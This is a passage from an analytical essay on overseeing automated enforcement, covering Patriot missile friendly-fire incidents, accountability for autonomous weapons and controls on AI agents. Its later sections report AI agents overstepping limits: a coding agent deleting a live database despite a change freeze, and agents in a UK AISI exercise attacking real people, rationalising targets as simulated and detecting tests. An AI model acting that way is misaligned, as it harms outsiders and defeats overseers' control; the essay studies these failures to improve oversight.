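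Even complete records can be hard to use. In 2010 each market kept its own, and Schapiro told the Senate that existing tools often took weeks or longer to compile the data needed to identify large traders. Staff at the SEC and the CFTC, the futures regulator, published preliminary findings on 18 May and full findings only on 30 September, according to the CFTC's page *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The exchanges had decided which trades to cancel on the day of the crash, long before anyone had established its cause.

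The short deadlines suit professional firms better than ordinary investors. Only a member firm can file a complaint with Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange. If a stop-loss order sells someone's shares at 8 a.m. and they notice at lunch, the 30-minute deadline has passed, and they depend on their broker or an exchange official having spotted the error. Errors that run over several days have a later limit. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* allows officials to cancel a whole series of trades based on the same false information about a security, but that provision no longer applies once the trades have reached their settlement date.

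Deciding how much to return is harder when the trader has lost a position whose value keeps changing. Suppose an exchange wrongly liquidates a bet on bitcoin when the price is $91,000, and the price recovers to $110,000 a week later. Restoring only the collateral leaves out the gain the trader might have made. But paying the full gain assumes the trader would have held the position all week. And if the exchange pays only when prices recover, the trader gets the possible gain without the risk of a loss.

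## Weapons that fire without approval of each target

Some armed forces let software choose and attack targets, under certain conditions, without a person approving each one, even though a missile strike cannot be undone the way an exchange can cancel a trade. The rule these weapons apply is a description of a hostile object, and the consequence for an object that matches it is destruction.

The United States has had such weapons for decades. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report, lists the Navy's Phalanx gun and Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot missiles as examples. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft within two weeks and killed all three people aboard.

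### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station. The radar detects and tracks an object, and software compares how the object flies with stored descriptions of threats. The battery also sends a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code. This exchange is called identification friend or foe (IFF). The software may classify an object as hostile if it flies like a missile and does not reply.

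Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems, explains in *Patriot Wars* that the next step depends on the operating mode. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are more aircraft and more ambiguous objects. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode because the software was "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual situations. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles.

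A ballistic missile flying at 1.5 kilometres a second would arrive 40 seconds after radar identified it 60 kilometres away, and the interceptor needs some of that time to reach it. If an operator has 30 seconds and takes ten over each decision, they can approve three launches. If ten missiles arrive together, seven get through. Hawley criticises how the Army used automation, but he accepts that defence against an attack like this requires a great deal of it.

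This argument is much weaker when the battery faces a single object and has longer to decide, as it did in the first of the two shootdowns.

### The British Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq was descending towards a base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery queried the aircraft and got no reply. The Patriot crew fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

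As with the English speeding penalties, people approved this act, but the crew's approval added little to the computer's classification. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

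The British inquiry found eight contributory factors. The software's description of an anti-radiation missile covered models from around the world, so it was broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The inquiry thought it should have covered only the missiles Iraq was known to have. The aircraft's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that did not show in the cockpit. Unencrypted IFF could still have identified the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and could not see the wider airspace picture.

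The summary lists "autonomous" operation among the factors, but the word refers to this isolation from headquarters, not the automatic firing mode. Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause (Caplin, 2004).

The American investigation emphasised the Tornado's failed transponder. It found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, and no one faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

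Both findings about the crew can be right even though the rules of engagement were bad. The British inquiry concluded that the rules were not robust enough to protect friendly aircraft, but it had no authority over the army that wrote them. It could only recommend that the Americans receive its full report and that British liaison officers follow up on the American response.

### The American F/A-18

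After the Tornado's loss, commanders improvised a form of prior review. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

It failed on 2 April, when Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. By Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command centre ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. He did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor looked for a ballistic missile with its own seeker, found White's aircraft instead and killed him.

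US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that Central Command concluded that two batteries and the command centre had all mistaken the aircraft itself for a missile, and that the centre then ordered two missiles launched. The accounts agree that the centre gave the decisive order, but disagree on whether the person who gave it meant to fire. If Hawley is right, that person took part in the attack without approving it.

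Central Command also found that the second battery's report had made everyone more confident. But two batteries with the same kind of radar and software can make the same mistake, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair and an example of hindsight bias. Central Command decided that no discipline was warranted. Its summary, published more than 20 months after White's death, did not explain how the operators came to make the mistake. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

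### Two mistakes in eleven engagements

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, examined Patriot's performance in the war. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. Meanwhile, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

Patriots made two mistaken attacks in 41,000 flights, an error rate of about 0.005 per cent. If each of the coalition's roughly 60 batteries had observed every flight, there would have been nearly 2.5 million chances to make a mistake, and the error rate would be below one in a million. But Patriots engaged only 11 targets, so 18 per cent of the engagements were wrong, the same share as in the worked example of Dutch parking charges. Enemy missiles were rare among all those aircraft, so even a low error rate made a large share of the engagements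 wrong. A classifier looking for a rare offence on a social platform has the same problem.

The Defense Science Board concluded that the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but not this war, and recommended more operator control. The Air Force had already gone further after White's death by barring Patriot crews from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to get permission to shoot at a ballistic missile, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. The rule was not tested, because no more Iraqi missiles arrived.

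A narrower rule could have required approval to fire at lone objects that the software classified as anti-radiation missiles, while leaving the automatic mode available against a salvo of ballistic missiles. That rule might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have saved White, because the software had classified his aircraft, or the false track, as a ballistic missile.

The Army had evidence of the danger before anyone died. There were reports of near misses in the 1991 war, and similar errors occurred in later tests. The Defense Science Board said many exercises had shown that the encrypted IFF performed poorly. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning about the risks of automated air defence, and one of the Army's investigators later told him it had predicted everything that happened. A mistaken classification that does not lead to a launch harms nobody, so an army can review such errors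 afterward in time to prevent the first death.

### Reviews before a weapon enters service

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine in advance whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts this review itself and does not have to publish the result. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews.

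Legal reviewers could have correctly approved Patriot and still missed the problem. Firing at an ally by mistake does not normally violate the laws of war, which mainly protect civilians, prisoners and the wounded. The danger also came from how the Army set up and used the weapon. Reviewers who treated the threat descriptions as part of the weapon might have asked why they were so broad, but they could not have foreseen that a battery would go to war without its radios.

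US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires weapons with autonomous functions to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can do this by deciding where, when and against what to switch the weapon on, without approving each target. The directive also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

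Some systems are exempt from that senior approval, including those that defend bases or ships with crews against sudden or massed attacks while an operator supervises. A Patriot battery guarding a base would probably qualify. The exemption makes sense because such attacks leave little time to respond, but it depends on the operator being able to supervise.

Hawley doubts that operators can. He says air defence units worked for about 20 years under a similar requirement for "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined and could mean little more than having someone sit at the console. In his view, a crew without enough training turns a supervised system into a fully automatic one. People are bad at watching a screen for hours in case something urgent happens, and automation bias makes them less likely to question the computer when it does.

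ARI wants the Pentagon to certify weapons before it awards a contract, since brittleness and opacity are design problems that are hard to fix later. Patriot supports part of this argument, because its automatic mode was designed with few points at which operators could intervene. But certification before the contract would not have dealt with the short training or the missing IFF codes.

### Who can be held responsible afterwards

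A military investigation can find the cause of a mistaken attack and recommend punishment, but the armed forces are usually judging themselves. Lawsuits offered little help in White's case, because *Feres v. United States* (1950) generally bars American service members and their families from suing the federal government over deaths in service.

Under the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, a military commander is liable for failing to prevent crimes by their forces that they knew or should have known about. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak et al., 2026) explains why this rule is difficult to apply to autonomous weapons. Software cannot form criminal intent, and a weapon acting at machine speed may give its commander no warning. In the *Blaškić* case, the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held that knowing of a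 low risk was not enough under its own rules. The Rome Statute's "should have known" is broader, so the question remains open.

State responsibility avoids this problem because an army's conduct counts as the conduct of its state, whether a person or a machine fired the weapon. The injured party still has to show that the state broke an international obligation and find a court with jurisdiction over that state.

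In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can fairly be blamed for what some machines do. People are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. If the machine changes its own rules by learning from experience, neither its maker nor its operator can predict and control it. Society must then either give up such machines or accept harm for which no one is responsible.

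Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that none of the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine can fairly be held responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon. The programmer cannot foresee every choice the weapon will make, the officer does not control those choices, and punishing a machine is meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

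People had written the rules that Patriot's software followed, and Hawley had predicted how they could fail, so the case does not fit the gap that Matthias described. Sparrow's argument is also weaker here, because senior officers had chosen to rely on the automatic mode despite warnings. The inquiries identified many contributing decisions but held nobody to account for them, which is closer to Bovens's problem of many hands. A weapon that learned to recognise targets from data would be nearer to Matthias's case, although people would still choose the data, test the weapon and decide to use it.

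The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was concerned that human operators of automated systems are wrongly blamed for failures they had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technology's reputation. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

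The reprimand proposed for the tactical director fits Elish's account well. He had seconds to overrule a system that the Army had taught its crews to trust. But Central Command declined to discipline him, and the Tornado investigation cleared the crew, so the operators did not bear the blame. Sparing them was fair, but it did not hold anyone higher up accountable for the training or the software.

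Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, argued in *War Torts* (2016) that an autonomous weapon could cause a serious violation of the laws of war without any person having acted intentionally or recklessly, so nobody would be guilty of a war crime. She proposed that the state that used the weapon should be liable anyway, much as a company can owe compensation for harm from a dangerous activity even if it was careful. Victims would not need to find a guilty individual, and governments would have a financial reason to buy safer weapons.

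Crootof's proposal would probably not have covered the Patriot deaths, since mistaken attacks on one's own side are not normally violations of the laws of war. It fits cases with civilian victims better. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes, which had the Aegis system, decided to fire on an aircraft that turned out to be an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. A war tort would have made such a payment a legal duty, though Iran would still have needed a court that both countries accepted. Compensation does not ensure that anyone will correct the software, so it works best alongside a public investigation.

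### The UN talks in November 2026

Most governments want new international rules on autonomous weapons. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. In 2023 its members asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement but did not decide whether it would be binding. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported using that work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

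The experts agreed on a set of elements that month. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries then proposed 25 days of treaty negotiations in 2027, Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer suggested a slower timetable, with a draft protocol due by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

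However, the convention's members decide by consensus, so a large majority is not enough. On 21 November its review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, because the United States and Russia, among others, opposed one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that, as a compromise, the expert group will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding.

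The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war cover these weapons. Those laws do apply, but supporters of a treaty say governments did not write them with automated targeting in mind. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it (ICRC, 2026), and three days later its president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the fighting beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026).

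The Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Patriot's history suggests that the phrase will need a precise definition. Without one, a government could comply just by putting someone at the console. A treaty could specify how long an operator must have to decide, what information they must see and how often they must practise rejecting false alarms.

### Telling legislators within 72 hours

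Autonomous cyber weapons are even harder for outsiders to review, because the attack may be secret and the victim may not know who carried it out. Malik and colleagues propose that a government notify a committee of its legislature within 72 hours of authorising one. The duty would cover offensive software that can start an attack without a person approving it in real time and that might affect civilian infrastructure. It would exclude purely defensive systems.

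The notice would confirm that officials had established who authorised and commanded the deployment and had weighed the expected harm against the military advantage. It would also identify the intended targets and foreseeable side effects. The committee could question, in closed session, the staff who made the assessment, and would publish a redacted summary. Because the committee could not veto the attack, this would not be prior review, even if the notice arrived before the weapon acted.

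Malik and colleagues expect the questioning to discourage empty paperwork, because keeping a false story consistent under questioning is harder than writing a false memo. They know of no direct test of this. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, the notice is a fire alarm and the questioning is a police patrol.

The proposal would require less new law if existing committees could receive the notice. Malik and colleagues examined six and found that the laws giving them access to secrets often keep them away from current operations:

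| Legislative body | Obstacle to receiving the notice |
|---|---|
| US congressional intelligence committees | None for covert action, but military cyber operations go to other committees |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Can examine a particular operation only if it and the prime minister agree that it is not ongoing |
| Australian intelligence and security committee | Cannot review particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |
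| French parliamentary intelligence delegation | Cannot see current operations or the government's instructions for them |
| German parliamentary control panel | Oversees the intelligence services, not the armed forces' cyber units |
| Indian defence committee | Has no legal right to classified briefings |

At most one of the six, the American pair of intelligence committees, could lawfully receive the notice today. Even in the United States, a military cyber operation would normally appear only in a quarterly briefing to the defence committees. By contrast, the Pentagon must tell those committees within 48 hours about a sensitive operation to kill or capture a particular person. Congress could fix this by requiring a notice for each autonomous cyber deployment.

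As a check, a large language model also classified the six bodies in three separate runs, and in each run only the American committees clearly qualified. This agreement is limited support, because runs of the same model may repeat the same error in reading a law. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the check does not replace a second human reviewer.

Malik and colleagues recommend adapting a Canadian rule that lets a minister block the review of an ongoing operation. The minister must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation does. They would add the 72-hour notice, so that someone outside the government already holds a record when the review begins. They also recognise that a government could avoid the duty by never formally completing the internal finding that triggers it. The law should therefore attach the duty to the authorisation itself.

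Their three case studies show that legislative review was missing, but not that a notice would have changed anything. Only Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010 and which they attribute to the United States and Israel, involved a legislature with a suitable committee. They say no congressional committee heard about it before deployment, but they rely on journalists' reconstruction of a secret programme. If it was a covert action, American law already provided for telling Congress, so a failure to do so would cast doubt on whether another notice rule would work.

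The other two cases are NotPetya, Russian malware that caused an estimated $10 billion in damage in 2017, and Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign inside American infrastructure. Malik and colleagues concede that China has no comparable oversight body, and a Russian legislature notified about NotPetya might have done nothing. None of the three cases is a clear example of an autonomous AI weapon. People supervised Stuxnet's deployment, and NotPetya spread by itself without AI. Malik and colleagues describe Volt Typhoon as AI-driven, but its best-known technique is using tools already on the victim's network, which human hackers can do by hand.

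Speed is also a problem. NotPetya spread around the world within hours. If a government authorised a similar attack and launched it the same day, a notice on the third day would reach the committee after most of the damage was done.

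## AI agents that act without approval of each step

An AI agent is a program that receives a goal, plans steps towards it and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a database or an email account. It checks the result of each step and changes the plan if one fails. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats the use of outside tools as the main difference between an agent and a language model on its own, which only produces text.

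Many agents, such as those that book flights or write code, enforce nothing. But an agent that guards a company's network may cut off a computer or close an account without anyone's approval when it detects what looks like a break-in. As in missile defence, the reason is speed, since a thief can copy the company's files before an engineer has read the alert.

### Permissions, approvals, logs and undoing

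An agent's permissions determine which systems it can reach and what it can do there, and they are often wider than the user intended. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the example of a request to "update the project". This request does not authorise the agent to edit a colleague's record, but the user's login may let it do so.

Withholding a permission from an agent limits it more strongly than a written instruction does. In a publicised trial in 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's live database although its instructions declared a freeze on changes. The company restored the data from a backup. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), the agent's supplier then separated live data from test data, improved recovery and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. Nannini and colleagues similarly want ordinary software outside the language model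 to enforce permissions.

An agent's owner can also require it to ask for approval before certain actions. Shi and DiFranzo recommend that the agent ask just before the first change that matters and show the person exactly what that change will do. Asking after a payment has gone out is too late to stop it, and asking at every click defeats the purpose of having an agent.

Logs record what the agent did, and a halt switch stops it. Undoing its actions is harder, because reversing a command may not reverse its effects. Restoring a deleted file undoes the deletion, but restoring a draft does not unsend an email that the agent has already sent.

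### Why an agent is harder to review than a fixed rule

Anyone who could read the logic trees in Michigan's MiDAS could see that it treated an unanswered form as fraud. Changing that rule would have corrected every later case. But an agent chooses how to reach the goal its user sets, so there may be no such rule to find and change.

Reed, Austria and colleagues argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) that this weakens review in two ways. An agent may respond differently to the same situation next time, so one breach is weak evidence of whether it will commit another. And if someone asks an agent why it acted, it will produce a plausible explanation that may not match how it reached the decision. An employee who loses access to an account could therefore receive a fluent, specific explanation that is false.

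### A security agent at two in the morning

Suppose a company's agent notices at 2 a.m. that a laptop in the accounts department is sending a large amount of data to an unknown address. This could be theft or a badly timed backup. The agent can isolate the laptop at once or wait 15 minutes for an engineer.

Let p be the chance that the theft is real, D the loss from waiting if it is, and W the loss from isolating the machine if it is not. If the engineer always decides correctly, acting first is better when

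p × D > (1 − p) × W

Suppose p is 20 per cent, D is 10,000, and W is 500, the value of the work lost before someone reconnects a wrongly isolated laptop. The expected cost is 2,000 for waiting and 400 for acting first, so the agent should isolate the laptop. If the same alert concerns the server that takes customers' orders, W might be 50,000. Acting first would then have an expected cost of 40,000, so the agent should wait. It would need to be more than 83 per cent sure of a theft before isolating the server, compared with about 5 per cent for the laptop.

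If an engineer could review the action and restore the server within a minute instead of an hour, W would be far smaller and the agent could act on weaker evidence.

Ghanem proposes five criteria for how much freedom to give a security agent: how bad a mistake would be, how quickly someone could undo it, whether there is time for a person to decide, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the decision. The last criterion matters because an attacker who can fake the signs of a theft might get the agent to shut down the order server.

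The table applies this reasoning to the example. The entries on ranking alerts, blocking an address, isolating a server and changing the detection system follow Ghanem's recommendations. The column on outsiders reflects a concern that Shi and DiFranzo stress more.

| Possible act | Can someone undo it? | Time to decide | Effect on outsiders | Review that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank alerts for staff | Yes | Minutes | None | Occasional audit |
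| Block an outside address for an hour | Yes, it ends by itself | Seconds | Small | Sample audit |
| Isolate a laptop | Yes, apart from lost work | Minutes | Usually none | Prompt check afterwards |
| Isolate the order server | Yes, apart from lost orders | Minutes | Customers cannot order | Approval first, unless staff have tested automatic restoration |
| Suspend an employee's account | Yes, apart from missed work | Minutes | Clients may wait | Prompt check afterwards |
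| Delete the account and its files | Only from a backup | Days, after suspension | Clients may lose records | Approval first |
| Change what counts as an attack | Partly, and the effects are hard to trace | Days | Potentially large | Approval by whoever answers for the system |

"Closing an account" can mean suspending it or deleting it. Suspension stops a thief almost as well as deletion, and it gives a person days to decide whether to delete anything. The employee also needs a way to complain that does not depend on the suspended account. Anthropic's appeal form would be a poor model for an employer whose agent had blocked the login, because banned users must log in to reach the form.

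### Approving every act or auditing a sample

Ghanem proposes that a named person set an "action envelope" in advance. In the example, the agent might be allowed to isolate up to five laptops an hour, for an hour each, but never the order server. The agent acts immediately within the envelope, but a supervisor can halt it, and staff audit a sample of its actions. Any other action either requires approval or is unavailable to the agent. The five-laptop cap also works as a circuit breaker, like the daily limits on Dutch parking charges.

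Ghanem also argues for giving agents more freedom when delay would help the attacker or when there are too many actions to review properly. An engineer who must approve 1,000 actions in an eight-hour shift has about 29 seconds for each. Ghanem expects such approvals to become a formality and predicts that auditing a sample would catch more errors.

Auditing a random sample does better than approving each act only if someone uses the findings to narrow the agent's permissions or correct a cause shared by several errors. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 acts are wrong. An inattentive engineer who catches only 10 per cent of errors still prevents two, while an audit of 50 random acts would find one on average, after it had taken effect. Ghanem's paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. Its prediction is based on earlier studies of how people monitor reliable machines. According to the paper, the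 prediction would be refuted if approvers kept catching as many errors even as the volume rose.

A second AI system could check every act without getting tired, but it may have the same blind spots as the first. Ghanem suggests measuring this with a ratio:

ρ = share of the agent's own errors the checker misses ÷ share of independently planted errors it misses

The ratio ρ is the share of the agent's own errors that a checker misses, divided by the share of planted errors it misses. A ratio of 1 means that the checker is independent of the agent. Suppose a checker misses 25 per cent of planted errors but 60 per cent of the agent's own, so ρ is 2.4. If the agent makes 2,000 errors a year, a company that tested the checker only on planted errors would expect 500 to get through, but 1,200 would. The two Patriot batteries that agreed about Nathan White's aircraft may also have been prone to the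 same errors as each other.

Using different models helps somewhat. Ghanem cites a 2026 experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who had coding agents write 48 versions of the same program. The versions often failed on the same inputs, but a majority vote among three cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Buying from two suppliers does not guarantee that the models will differ that much, because both suppliers may have used the same public training data.

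In Ghanem's scheme, people keep three jobs, none of which requires approving individual acts: deciding what the system is supposed to do, answering for it, and being able to stop it from outside.

### What public documents show

Shi and DiFranzo are more worried about what happens after a mistake. They argue that when people stop watching each step, checking moves into the software around the agent. If that software only keeps a log, the user has to find and prove the error, perhaps when it is too late to change the result. They conclude that review after the fact is not enough, and that someone must be able to intervene while the action can still be changed.

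One study examined 63 documents about AI agents published since 2020 to see what the public can learn about controls on these agents. The documents were 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical manuals and governance frameworks. The study recorded whether each document described a control clearly, described it partly, or left it unclear or absent.

| What the document describes | Clearly | Partly |
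|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent can use | 40 | 15 |
| Monitoring or logs | 37 | 23 |
| A check placed before an important act | 6 | 40 |
| An independent checker | 4 | 36 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 |
| A way for people to challenge the act | 1 | 28 |

Many documents mentioned human review or recovery without specifying when the review took place or which effects people could undo. Only one clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it was a general work on designing AI that people can contest rather than a study of a particular agent.

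The counts are good evidence of a gap in public documentation, but weaker evidence about products. Research papers can be expected to describe what an agent can do and omit complaints procedures. The 17 other documents showed the same pattern, but that is a small group. Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents for their technical detail rather than at random, and one person did the main coding, with no second coder to check consistency. They also acknowledge that companies may have unpublished controls.

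Shi and DiFranzo's argument about timing does not depend on the counts, and it is closer to Ghanem's than it first appears. Like Ghanem, they accept automatic action when people can easily reverse it, and want a stronger check beforehand when people cannot. They also consider people who never chose to use the agent. A customer whose order failed when the server went down does not know that an agent was involved. Shi and DiFranzo would give such a person notice, a reference number for the act, the name of the organisation responsible and a way to seek a remedy.

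### What an inquiry can find out afterwards

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was running a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the models' safety filters off. According to its *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of 122 runs and targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project. A human maintainer refused the code, and the Institute's investigation found no resulting harm.

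The Institute's staff used the halt switch to stop every run within an hour of the first alarm, but that alarm came from general security monitoring, three days after the behaviour began.

The Institute could see from the logs what the agents had done, but it also wanted to know why. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took a summary of the agent's work from just before a harmful step and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they asked the model whether going ahead would harm a real person.

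Given enough added evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would cause harm, but it attacked anyway when it continued the task from the same summary. It still attacked in 3 of 25 trials when a section told it not to, which is another reason to rely on permissions more than instructions. Five of the six other models in this comparison also often attacked after similar evidence, although they too said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

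Investigators can rerun an AI agent's decision with one fact changed to test whether better information would have altered its conduct. No inquiry could have done this with the Tornado crew's decision. Reed and colleagues may therefore be too pessimistic about learning from a single breach, since reruns can reveal a pattern even if investigators cannot trust the agent's own account of its reasons.

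Mythos 5 had often stated that the people it targeted were simulated, but the investigators judged its reasons invalid. For instance, it treated signs that the maintainer used AI tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI. The investigators suspect that it reasoned towards whatever conclusion would let it finish the task, but they could not determine from the record whether it in any sense believed what it wrote. They also could not trace the behaviour to a cause in its training, which would have required detailed information from Anthropic.

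The replays were simulations too, and a model that notices this may behave differently. The investigators left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the result. They shared the records with METR, an independent evaluator, for a separate review. Anthropic also examined the records and counted such acts in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026).

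Logs are also of little use until someone searches the right ones. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records from other tests, which found three cases of Anthropic's models entering real outside systems. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic came across records that the search had missed, and they contained a fourth case, from January.

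The company then scanned about 481 million records. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the search found no other case as serious. A random audit would almost certainly have missed cases this rare. But Claude was reviewing the conduct of other Claude models, so Ghanem's question about shared blind spots applies to this search too.

### Agents that change after approval

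The EU's AI Act does not mention agents, but Nannini and colleagues show that they meet its definition of an AI system. The duties under the Act depend on what an agent does and whom it affects. They are light for an agent that answers customers' questions, whereas one that ranks job applicants is high-risk.

Providers of high-risk systems must show that they meet the Act's requirements before selling them, and a substantial later change can require a new assessment. An agent's behaviour may drift as it builds up memory and reacts to results. Unless that drift can be traced, nobody can tell whether the agent in use still behaves like the one that passed. England's motorway cameras had a similar problem when they were upgraded after type approval, but National Highways at least knew the date of the upgrade. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot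 currently comply with the Act. They also warn that training by reward may teach an agent to evade the human oversight that Article 14 requires.

The conclusion is based on the legislation and the draft technical standards of January 2026. Most of those drafts were still confidential and open to change, so the paper's account of what the final standards will have to cover is inferred from the text of the Act.

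### Supervising agents with an agent

Regulators usually supervise firms by reading what the firms report about past conduct. Reed and colleagues studied the AI Act and British rules on online platforms, data protection and financial services, and they expect this kind of supervision to work poorly for agents. The firm may be unable to explain what its agent did, and it may prefer not to look closely because thorough monitoring produces evidence of its own breaches. The researchers want regulators to have live access to logs and test results, and possibly the power to suspend a system.

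People could not read that much material, so the supervision would have to be automated. The Mills Review, a 2026 report for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) on AI in retail finance, recommended that the FCA develop an "AI-enabled agentic supervisory model", in which the regulator would use AI agents to help supervise firms.

The best reason for a supervisor to collect data from many firms is that many rely on the same few AI models. If an update makes a model refuse valid insurance claims, each insurer might see only a handful of odd cases, but a supervisor with data from all of them could see the pattern. Australia's tribunal lacked such combined data when it overturned Robodebts one at a time.

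However, if the FCA's agent ran on the same model as the insurers' agents, it might classify the refusals as correct. The FCA would need to measure ρ before relying on the agent. If the agent only flagged problems, the FCA would need enough staff to follow them up. If it could suspend a firm's system by itself, it would be an automated enforcer too, and firms would need a quick way to challenge its decisions. Reed and colleagues' legal analysis, which Microsoft funded, does not test any supervisory system.

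### Developer, deployer or user

In the security example, one company developed the model, a second deployed it by adapting it for network defence, and a third used it to guard its computers. (The AI Act confusingly calls the third company the "deployer".) The mistake harmed an employee or customer. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not where its customers will use it. The third company knows how much harm losing the order server would do but may not know that the model misclassifies backups as theft.

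Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible and hold the others responsible according to their knowledge, control and contribution to the risk. They suggest judging an agent's decision by whether it was at least as good as a human's would have been. The unpredictability that worried Matthias only partly excuses the user, since the company still chose to give the agent power over its order server. The Dutch tax authority made a similar excuse after its automated scoring wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters. Reed and colleagues report that it argued no human had decided to discriminate, and that the data protection authority rejected this argument.

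The company using the agent is the easiest party for the person harmed to find. An employee should not have to work out which of three companies caused the error before getting an account back. The employer can restore the account, pay for the loss and then claim against its suppliers. But a fault in the model will recur at every other company that uses the model until the developer fixes it. Companies that use agents therefore need a contract or a regulation that makes suppliers share what they know and act on reports. FCA rules already require financial firms to obtain some of this cooperation from companies they outsource work to.

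Responsibility for the July incident was also divided. The Institute had left internet access open and set the task incorrectly in some runs, while Anthropic had trained the model. Both published accounts of their part, and the Institute contacted the people affected. METR can question both but has no power to penalise either.
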